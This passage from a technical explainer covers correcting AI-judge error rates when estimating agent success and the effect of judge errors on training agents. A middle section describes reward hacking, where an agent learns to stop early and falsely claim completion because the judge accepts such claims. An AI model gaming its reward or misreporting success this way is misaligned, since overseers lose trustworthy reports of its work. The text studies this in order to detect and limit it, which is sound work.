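In the running example the ratio is 2.45, which would split 200 labels into 142 failures and 58 successes. The margin would then be 10.7 points, compared with 12.2 for an equal split. But the rule assumes that the judge makes few errors, so that p is close to b. Here the judge accepts 29% of attempts when only 15% succeed, so the rule assigns too few labels to failures. Without that assumption, the best ratio is

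n_F / n_S = (1 − b)/b × √[f(1 − f) / (r(1 − r))],

which comes to 5.7, or 170 failures and 30 successes. That is the mix a random sample would contain anyway, and it gives a margin of 10.4 points. Special allocation helps more when the judge's two error rates are very different.

Any planned mix of successes and failures is harder to obtain because a developer must label an attempt to learn whether it succeeded. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot sample, such as ten successes and ten failures, and use the judge's error rates on it to plan the rest of the labelling. At a base rate of 15%, finding ten successes requires labelling about 67 attempts. A developer could find them faster by labelling mostly attempts that the judge accepted, but this would inflate both the measured recall and the measured false positive rate unless the developer reweighted the labels.

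### A weak judge and 300 new attempts

The Browserbase set shows how poorly the correction can work with a weak judge. Its 106 labelled attempts contain 17 successes and 89 failures, and WebJudge's J on them is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48. Suppose the same agent makes 300 more attempts at tasks of the same kind, and the judge accepts 144 (48%). The corrected success rate is (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.48, or about 17%.

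The three terms of the variance are 0.00083 for the new attempts, 0.00187 for the false positive rate and 0.00017 for recall. Dividing their sum by 0.48² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 11 points and a margin of 22 points. The adjusted interval runs from 0% to about 41%.

The 106 human labels alone give a success rate of 16%, plus or minus 7 points. Using the judge on 300 more attempts tripled that margin. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, not as direct evidence that 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded. It calculates the success rate from the gap between 48% and 40%, both of which are uncertain, and dividing by 0.48 doubles the error in that gap. Even if the judge graded unlimited new attempts, the margin would be about 18 points.

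The corrected estimate is still much better than the judge's raw score of 48%, which is about 32 points too high. But correction doesn't always improve on the raw score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw score. This can happen near the success rate at which false successes and false failures cancel, because the raw score has little bias there and the correction mostly adds noise.

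Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. With a large labelled sample and unlimited attempts graded by the judge, the condition is

b(1 − b) × J² ≥ (1 − b) × f(1 − f) + b × r(1 − r).

For WebJudge in this example, the left side is about 0.03 and the right side about 0.22. A judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must grade at least 85% of each correctly to meet the condition when half the attempts succeed, 91% when 15% succeed, and 96% when 5% do. With the error rates Sun and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.8 on their full set, the condition holds when the true success rate is between about 18% and 84%, which excludes the hardest benchmarks.

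Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's average without estimating recall or the false positive rate. It adds the human acceptance rate minus the judge's, both measured on the labelled attempts, to the judge's acceptance rate on the new attempts. On the Browserbase set, humans accepted 16.0% of attempts and WebJudge accepted about 48.1%, a difference of −32.1 points. Adding this to the judge's 48% on the 300 new attempts gives 15.9%.

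The margin is 11 points, half that of the Rogan-Gladen estimate, because PPI doesn't divide by J. It is still wider than the 7-point margin from human labels alone, because plain PPI gives full weight to a noisy judge.

The tuned version, PPI++, lets the developer choose that weight:

estimate = human rate on labelled attempts + λ × (judge's rate on new attempts − judge's rate on labelled attempts).

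If the judge accepts more of the new attempts than of the labelled ones, the new ones probably contain more successes, and λ determines how far to raise the estimate in response. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. With m labelled attempts and n new ones, the value with the lowest variance is

λ = n/(n + m) × b(1 − b) × J / [p(1 − p)].

For WebJudge this is about 0.19, so the judge gets little weight. The next table compares the four methods on this case and on the running example, using 200 labelled attempts and 1,000 attempts graded only by the judge.

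| Method | WebJudge case: 95% margin | Running example: 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 22 points | 10.4 points |
| Plain PPI | 11 points | 6.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Tuned PPI | 6.7 points | 4.5 points |

(The margins assume that the labelled and new attempts come from the same agent and the same mix of tasks.)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering of the three corrections holds generally in large samples. Plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and tuned PPI has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which fits the success rate and both error rates to all the data at once, reaches the same minimum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained form of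 maximum likelihood that can also allow the judge's performance to vary across kinds of output.

In simulations with 2,000 items, Chen and colleagues found that tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. When the judge correctly graded only 60% of successes and 60% of failures, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

The difference was smaller but still large on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges had J values from 0.14 to 0.46, and each estimate used only 40 to 50 human labels. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were too wide to be of much use.

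### How many human labels a judge can save

Tuned PPI improves the WebJudge estimate only slightly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that this reflects a general limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the Matthews correlation. However many attempts the judge grades, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

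1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. This assumes that the labelled attempts are a random sample of the attempts being scored, and that the method uses nothing except the verdicts and labels. The next table applies the limit to several judges from earlier sections.

| Judge | True success rate | ρ² | Each label is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50% | 0.36 | 1.56 labels |
| Running example | 15% | 0.22 | 1.29 labels |
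| Running example | 5% | 0.10 | 1.11 labels |
| WebJudge, Browserbase error rates | 16% | 0.12 | 1.14 labels |
| WebJudge, error rates from the 2025 audit | 97% | 0.07 | 1.08 labels |
| Claude Opus 4.8, error rates on Sun and colleagues' full set | 43% | 0.63 | 2.7 labels |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same error rates | 15% | 0.46 | 1.9 labels |

The judge in the running example has the same error rates in all three rows, but it saves fewer human labels as successes become rarer. At a 15% success rate, 100 human labels with unlimited judging are worth about 129 human labels without the judge.

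Dorner and colleagues are best known for a simpler limit: a judge no more accurate than the agent can at most double the value of the human labels. If the judge agrees with humans on at least half of the attempts, but on no larger a share than the agent completes, ρ² is at most one half. The comparison makes most sense when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. The limit doesn't cover an agent that completes 15% of its tasks, because the judge's agreement would have to be both at least 50% and at most 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 can exceed the limit at a success rate of 43% because it agrees with humans on about 90% of attempts, a larger share than the agent completes.

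The limit does apply to the strongest web agents. With its error rates from the 2025 audit, WebJudge would agree with humans on about 77% of attempts by an agent that succeeds 97% of the time. The exact figure in the table, 1.08, is far below two. The judge would wrongly mark so many of this agent's successes as failures that a failure verdict would give the developer little information.

Dorner and colleagues tested how far AI judges could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Using a judge was worth more than doubling the number of labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. In the earlier applications of PPI that they review, the method was rarely worth more than having 1.5 times as many labels.

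A judge that often agrees with humans doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. In the running example, a judge that ignored the attempts and accepted a random 15% of them would report the right success rate on average and agree with the human labels 74.5% of the time. It would still save no labels, because its verdicts would be unrelated to the outcomes.

Using a judge's scores can save more labels than using its yes-or-no verdicts. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using the judge's answer probabilities instead of fixed answers consistently increased the savings. In the running example, where the judge rated attempts from 1 to 5, accepting every attempt rated 3 or higher makes each label worth at most 1.29. If the developer instead estimates the share of successes at each rating, the limit rises to about 1.58, because a 5 no longer counts the same as a 3. Chen and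 colleagues use the same approach for rating scales, although it needs enough labelled attempts at each rating.

### When the base rate changes

So far, PPI has looked better than Rogan-Gladen, but PPI requires the labelled attempts to contain the same share of successes as the new ones, apart from chance differences. Lee and colleagues point out that the two shares often differ, because researchers build labelled sets to study a judge's errors or collect them long before the attempts being scored.

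Suppose a developer labels a set of attempts, half of which succeeded, then uses it to correct scores on a benchmark where 15% of attempts succeed. In both sets, the judge accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate (true rate 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | (0.29 − 0.20) / 0.60 | 15% |
| Plain PPI | 0.29 + (0.50 − 0.50) | 29% |
| Tuned PPI, with many new attempts | 0.50 + 0.60 × (0.29 − 0.50) | 37% |
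| Human labels alone | 0.50 | 50% |

On the balanced labelled set, the judge's false successes and false failures cancel, so plain PPI makes no correction. Tuned PPI does worse because it relies more on the labelled set's success rate, which differs from the new benchmark's. Rogan-Gladen remains accurate because it uses the labelled set only to estimate the judge's error rates on successful and failed attempts. In a simulation with a true success rate of 50%, Lee and colleagues varied the labelled set's rate from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

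This makes the Rogan-Gladen correction useful with a deliberately balanced set such as *CUARewardBench*, but only if the judge has the same recall and false positive rate on the new attempts. These rates may differ because the set leaves out the hardest and easiest tasks.

### When the agent or the tasks change

In the previous section's example of three invented agents, a developer might label only agent A's attempts and use those labels to correct all three scores, even though the judge accepts 30% of B's failures and only 20% of A's and C's.

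| Agent | True rate | Judge's score | Rogan-Gladen with A's error rates | Plain PPI with A's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 29% | 15% | 15% |
| B | 15% | 37.5% | 29% | 23.5% |
| C | 25% | 35% | 25% | 21% |

Rogan-Gladen gives the correct success rate for C, because the judge's error rates are the same on C as on A, even though the two agents' success rates differ. It widens B's false lead over A from 8.5 points to 14. Plain PPI subtracts the same 14 points from every score, so its estimates for B and C are both wrong. Both methods leave B wrongly ahead of C, as in the raw scores, because a correction that uses the same labels for every agent can change the gaps between agents but can't fix a wrong ranking.

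Fiedler studied this problem with simulations and real questions. In one simulation, the second model was truly 5 points better than the first, and the judge's J was 0.3 for the first model. When J was 0.6 for the second model, a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

The real questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper reports a case where using the same judge error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

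Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero. He notes that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. J can stay the same while both error rates change. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of a new agent's successes and 30% of its failures, instead of 80% and 20%. J is still 0.60, but if the new agent's true success rate is 15%, its measured rate would be 39%, and correcting that with the old error rates would give 32%. Developers should therefore compare recall and the false positive rate separately.

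A new mix of tasks can cause the same problem even with the same agent. If a judge accepts 10% of failures on short tasks and 30% on long ones, its overall false positive rate is 20% when failures are split evenly between the two, but 30% on a benchmark with only long tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score and combining the results. Each group needs its own labelled successes and failures, which are hard to collect when successes are rare.

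The next table lists what a developer needs after each kind of change.

| What has changed | Rogan-Gladen with old labels | PPI with old labels | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share of successes | Valid | Biased | No new labels for Rogan-Gladen |
| The agent | Valid only if both error rates stay the same | Usually biased | Labels from the new agent's attempts |
| The mix of tasks | Valid only if both error rates stay the same | Usually biased | Labels from the new tasks, or error rates for each type of task |
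| The judge's model, prompt or evidence | Biased until the judge is rerun | Biased until the judge is rerun | New verdicts on the old labelled attempts |

A change of judge takes the least work to handle, since the human labels describe the attempts and can be reused with any judge. A new agent takes more work because people have to grade a random sample of its attempts. These labels give an unbiased success rate by themselves, and tuned PPI can use the judge's verdicts on other attempts to narrow the confidence interval. All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the corrected score.

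## What the two errors do when verdicts train the agent

A developer can correct a reported success rate at any time, but training builds the judge's errors into the agent. This is easiest to see in rejection fine-tuning, which trains a new agent on attempts the judge has accepted.

### Selecting attempts to imitate

The judge in the running example keeps 290 of 1,000 attempts, and 170 of those are unfinished. Suppose a stricter judge accepts 50% of successes and 2% of failures. It keeps 92 attempts, of which 75 are real successes. The share of real successes rises from 41% to 82%, but the developer has 45 fewer of them. Running 1,600 attempts instead of 1,000 would bring the number of real successes kept back to 120, along with only about 27 failures.

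The verifiers that filtered training examples for Fara-7B were closer to the first judge. At the error rates given earlier, they would keep about 122 successes and 142 failures from an agent that succeeds 15% of the time.

These totals hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are ten tries at each of 100 tasks. The agent completes each of 25 easy tasks five times, completes each of 25 hard tasks once, and never completes the other 50.

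| Tasks | True successes | First judge keeps | Stricter judge keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 easy tasks | 125 of 250 | 100 successes, 25 failures | 62.5 successes, 2.5 failures |
| 25 hard tasks | 25 of 250 | 20 successes, 45 failures | 12.5 successes, 4.5 failures |
| 50 tasks never completed | 0 of 500 | 100 failures | 10 failures |

(The table gives average counts.)

With the first judge, 145 of the 170 bad examples come from tasks that the agent rarely or never completes. The new agent would learn wrong solutions mainly on the tasks where it most needs good ones. The stricter judge removes most of these bad examples, but it also rejects the only success on about half of the hard tasks. An easy task has five successes, so the chance that the stricter judge rejects all of them is only about 3%.

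More attempts can make up for successes that the judge rejects at random, but not if it rejects every success at a task for the same reason, such as a requirement that the user never stated. Long tasks are especially at risk, since *VeriCUA* found that its verifier's recall falls as the number of requirements grows.

### Expected reward when the error rates are constant

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward of 1 when the judge accepts an attempt and 0 otherwise. Let R be the true outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success earns an average reward of r, the judge's recall, which equals f + J. A failure earns an average of f, the false positive rate. One formula covers both cases:

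expected reward = f + J × R.

The average of this over all of an agent's attempts is the success rate the judge measures, f + b·J. As long as J is positive and the error rates are the same for every kind of attempt, the agent can raise its average reward only by completing more tasks. The best agent under the judge's reward is then also the best under the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) starts from the same formula.

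Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the agent try each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the average removes f and leaves a signal scaled by J. In the running example, a success earns 0.6 more than a failure on average, instead of 1 more.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups, according to Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, the average gap between a success and a failure becomes

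J / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of attempts that the judge accepts. With the running example's judge, this is 0.60 / √(0.29 × 0.71), or 1.32. A perfect judge would give 2.80, so the signal shrinks by more than J alone suggests.

Rad and colleagues conclude that the sign of J determines whether training succeeds. If J is positive, the agent moves towards correct behaviour. If J is zero, the rewards give it no direction, and if J is negative, it learns to fail. As long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, for example, training would take roughly twice as many steps.

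The analysis includes two exceptions. First, an agent that never succeeds at a task has no correct behaviour to reinforce, however good the judge is. Second, many developers penalise the agent for drifting too far from the original model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves the final agent worse.

### When a shortcut earns more than the work

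The formula no longer protects the agent if the judge accepts some kinds of failure more often than others. For example, an agent might be able to either work carefully or stop early and report success, and judges tend to believe confident claims of completion.

Careful work succeeds 15% of the time. The judge accepts its successes and failures at the same rates as in the running example, so the average reward for careful work is 0.29. Stopping early succeeds only 2% of the time, but the judge accepts 40% of the failures because they look finished, along with 80% of the successes. The average reward for stopping early is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.40, or about 0.41, so training will favour it over careful work.

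| Attempts that stop early | Average reward | True success rate | Failures accepted | Accepted attempts that truly succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 13.7% | 22% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.35 | 8.5% | 31% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 3.3% | 38% | 7% |
| 100% | 0.41 | 2.0% | 40% | 4% |

In the first row, the agent's reward rises while its success rate falls from about 14% to 2%, even though the judge's J over all attempts is 0.58, well above zero. A much smaller difference would be enough, because stopping early earns more reward whenever the judge accepts more than 28% of the resulting failures.

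*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the errors the verifier accepts. In the example, a developer who saw only the first two columns of the table would think the agent was improving.

### Experiments on programming tasks

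Unit tests give nearly correct verdicts on programs, so researchers can corrupt those verdicts by known amounts to simulate a judge's errors. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers randomly flipped some of the test verdicts. They trained the model five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps each time, and measured how many of 594 other problems it solved on its first try.

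| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model solved 12.8% before training. As predicted, it improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. None of the noisy settings had caught up with clean training when the experiment ended, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually would.

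The two settings with a J of 0.3 come closest to testing which error is worse. The model did better when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs than when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. The gap is about eight of the 594 problems, and the results table doesn't report variation between runs.

Rad and colleagues say this result supports their theory, but the part they cite predicts the reverse. It predicts that, late in training, the model learns fastest when the verifier makes no false failures. The theory can still explain the result, because the model was solving few problems and was far from that late stage.

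With groups of eight and a success rate of 12.8%, the average gap between a success and a failure after standardising is about 0.75 with the strict verifier and 0.60 with the lenient one. At a success rate of 87.2%, the two figures swap. So for the same J, false successes weaken the signal more when successes are rare, and false failures weaken it more when successes are common.

Under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of programs that all get the same reward, so the strict verifier's advantage would be larger if it rejected every program in fewer groups. At a success rate of 12.8%, it rejects all eight programs in about 73% of groups, compared with 33% for a perfect verifier.

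Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate many errors of one kind. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed every test result in some groups of 16 programs. With 20% of groups reversed, which gives the same J as the running example's judge, the model's final score was within one percentage point of its score after training without reversals. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.9 to +1.8 points. The peak score fell by about 8 points with 40% of groups reversed and by about 30 points with 50% reversed.

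Reversing the results of individual programs did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B finished with a score of 88.3% when whole groups were reversed and 86.3% when individual results were. GLM4 9B scored 89.5% and 83.5%, though the 83.5% comes from a single run. Reversing individual results changes which programs in a group look best, much as a judge does when it misreads one attempt.

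Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately in 25 settings, but they point out that this can't show which error is worse, because they applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. If only one kind occurs, every program in the group gets the same score and GRPO gets no learning signal. If both occur, the signal reverses. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the mix of learning signals unchanged, apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers. Pairs of settings with swapped rates still differed by up to 2.6 points, which suggests how much single runs can vary.

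An AI judge tends to repeat its mistakes when a problem comes up again, whereas random errors change each time. Plesner and colleagues therefore replaced the unit tests with AI judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B started at 48.7% and peaked at 90.0% when trained with the real tests. It reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%.

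The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the model's real score fell, as in the example of the agent that stops early. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the rewards and real scores came from different problems, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the judge.

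### Experiments with computer-use agents

Most of the evidence on agents shows that they can improve with an imperfect judge. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) used CUAJudge as the reward in six applications, including office software, an email program and an astronomy program. CUAJudge compares the state of the computer before and after the attempt and looks for evidence that the agent met each requirement. Its verdicts agreed with human judgments 93% of the time.

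The agents gained 3 to 29 percentage points, as measured by the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers rather than by the judge used in training. The 93% agreement rate doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how much each one limited the gains.

Judge errors can also affect which tasks the agent practises in this system. After each round, the system substitutes harder tasks for those the agent has mastered and simpler parts for those it usually fails. If a judge accepts 20% of failures, a task the agent never completes appears to have a 20% success rate. Depending on the thresholds, the system may then generate more tasks of the same difficulty instead of the simpler ones the agent needs.

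Li and colleagues report that rewards from OS-Themis, their milestone-checking judge, significantly improved agents during reinforcement learning. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge in which one agent finds the decisive moments in an attempt and another examines the screenshots. The paper claims this is the first judge whose rewards match or beat the benchmarks' own rule-based rewards, measured by the trained agent's success on test tasks. That result is plausible because rule-based checkers often reject finished work.

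Sumyk and Kosovan tested more directly whether correcting for judge errors helps. They trained the agent UI-TARS with rewards from Qwen2-VL-7B, which saw only the request and the final screenshot. They wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of three operating systems, and set aside a third to measure the judge's error rates. They then used the Rogan-Gladen formula to replace each reward with (judge's reward − f) / J.

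With the running example's error rates, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.33. The average reward is then 0.80 × 1.33 − 0.20 × 0.33 = 1 for a success and 0.20 × 1.33 − 0.80 × 0.33 = 0 for a failure.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model for all systems, raw reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
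| One model for all systems, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One model per system, raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One model per system, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the uncorrected rewards improved the agent on every benchmark. Sumyk and Kosovan's results show a gain of at least 10 points on OSWorld, although they conclude that uncorrected rewards slightly harmed performance there.

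The correction added 1.4 to 2.0 points for the shared model and 1.4 to 8.5 points for the separate ones. It is unclear why it helped. Within one operating system, the correction only subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by another, so it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. GRPO would cancel the correction completely, but Sumyk and Kosovan used proximal policy optimization, an older method in which the size of the rewards can affect training.

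They also discounted rewards by the length of the attempt, so a rejected attempt brought a larger penalty when the agent gave up quickly. This may have discouraged it from stopping early. The published results don't include repeated runs, so chance could also account for some of the gain.

### Whether precision should come first

Lù and colleagues advise putting precision first, which is a good rule for selecting training examples except when it would discard the only success on a hard task.

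High precision isn't enough for reinforcement learning. A judge that accepts 10% of successes and no failures has perfect precision but a J of only 0.10. If the agent succeeds 15% of the time, this judge rejects all eight attempts in about 89% of groups of eight. The judge in the running example has a precision of only 41%, but its average signal would be more than four times as strong.

False failures can also train the agent to behave worse. Suppose the agent can use a second method that succeeds 25% of the time instead of 15%, but the judge accepts only 40% of that method's successes because it expects a different route. If the judge still accepts 20% of failures, the better method earns an average reward of 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, less than the 0.29 for the usual method. Training would teach the agent to stop using the better method.

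In mathematics, false failures seem to be the more pressing problem. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. For example, Plesner and colleagues cite a checker that rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because its answer key contains (6 − e²)/(6e²), which is the same number. They also cite TinyV, a 2025 project that improved training in mathematics by reducing false failures.

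Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They use a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, estimate the checker's false failure rate from the results, and use that estimate to correct the training signal.

These results don't contradict the advice to reduce false successes in agent training. A strict mathematics checker's remaining errors are mostly false failures, whereas most of the AI judges that Sun and colleagues tested on agents' attempts made more false successes than false failures. But there is little direct evidence from agent training. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained with a four-verdict vote did slightly better than the one trained on single verdicts, but the vote changed both error rates at once, so the experiment can't show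 which change helped. The vote raised J only if more than a third of the labelled attempts had succeeded.

On current evidence, a developer training an agent that rarely succeeds has good reason to reduce false successes first, particularly those that reward a shortcut. As the agent improves, false failures do more harm, and the judge may need to become more lenient.

### Limiting the damage

Applying one correction to the whole judge can't remove the incentive to stop early in the example above. If the developer uses the average error rates from the first row of that table, stopping early still earns 0.32 and careful work earns 0.12. Using separate error rates for each behaviour would give the correct values, 0.02 for stopping early and 0.15 for careful work. But the developer would have to recognise early stops and label enough of them to measure the judge's error rates on them.

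If the judge can abstain, the developer can leave undecided attempts out of training. *VeriCUA* abstains to avoid training labels that its evidence doesn't support. On OSWorld, its verifier has a J of 0.57 if abstentions count as refusals. Among the attempts it decides, recall is 97%, the false positive rate is 17% and J is 0.80.

Leaving out abstentions also keeps training from penalising the 42 real successes on which the verifier abstained. But the agent learns nothing from those successes, about a quarter of the total. If the verifier abstains mostly on long tasks, the agent will get little training on them.

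The developer also needs to remeasure the judge's error rates as the agent changes. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that an improving agent reaches new screens and states, where the judge may have different error rates. In the example of the agent that stops early, the judge accepts 22% of failures at first and 38% by the time 90% of attempts stop early, even though the judge hasn't changed.

A developer can notice this with little effort by checking a random sample of accepted attempts. In a sample of 30, about 11 would be real successes at the start of the running example and about 2 when 90% of attempts stop early. The developer should also check some rejected attempts, but false failures are harder to find when successes are rare. In the example, only about 4 of every 100 rejected attempts are real successes.

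The results of such checks can also feed back into training. Moya and colleagues use audits of correctness to build a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely. It works only if its effect is stronger than the verifier's tendency to reinforce errors. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the responses was enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correctness.
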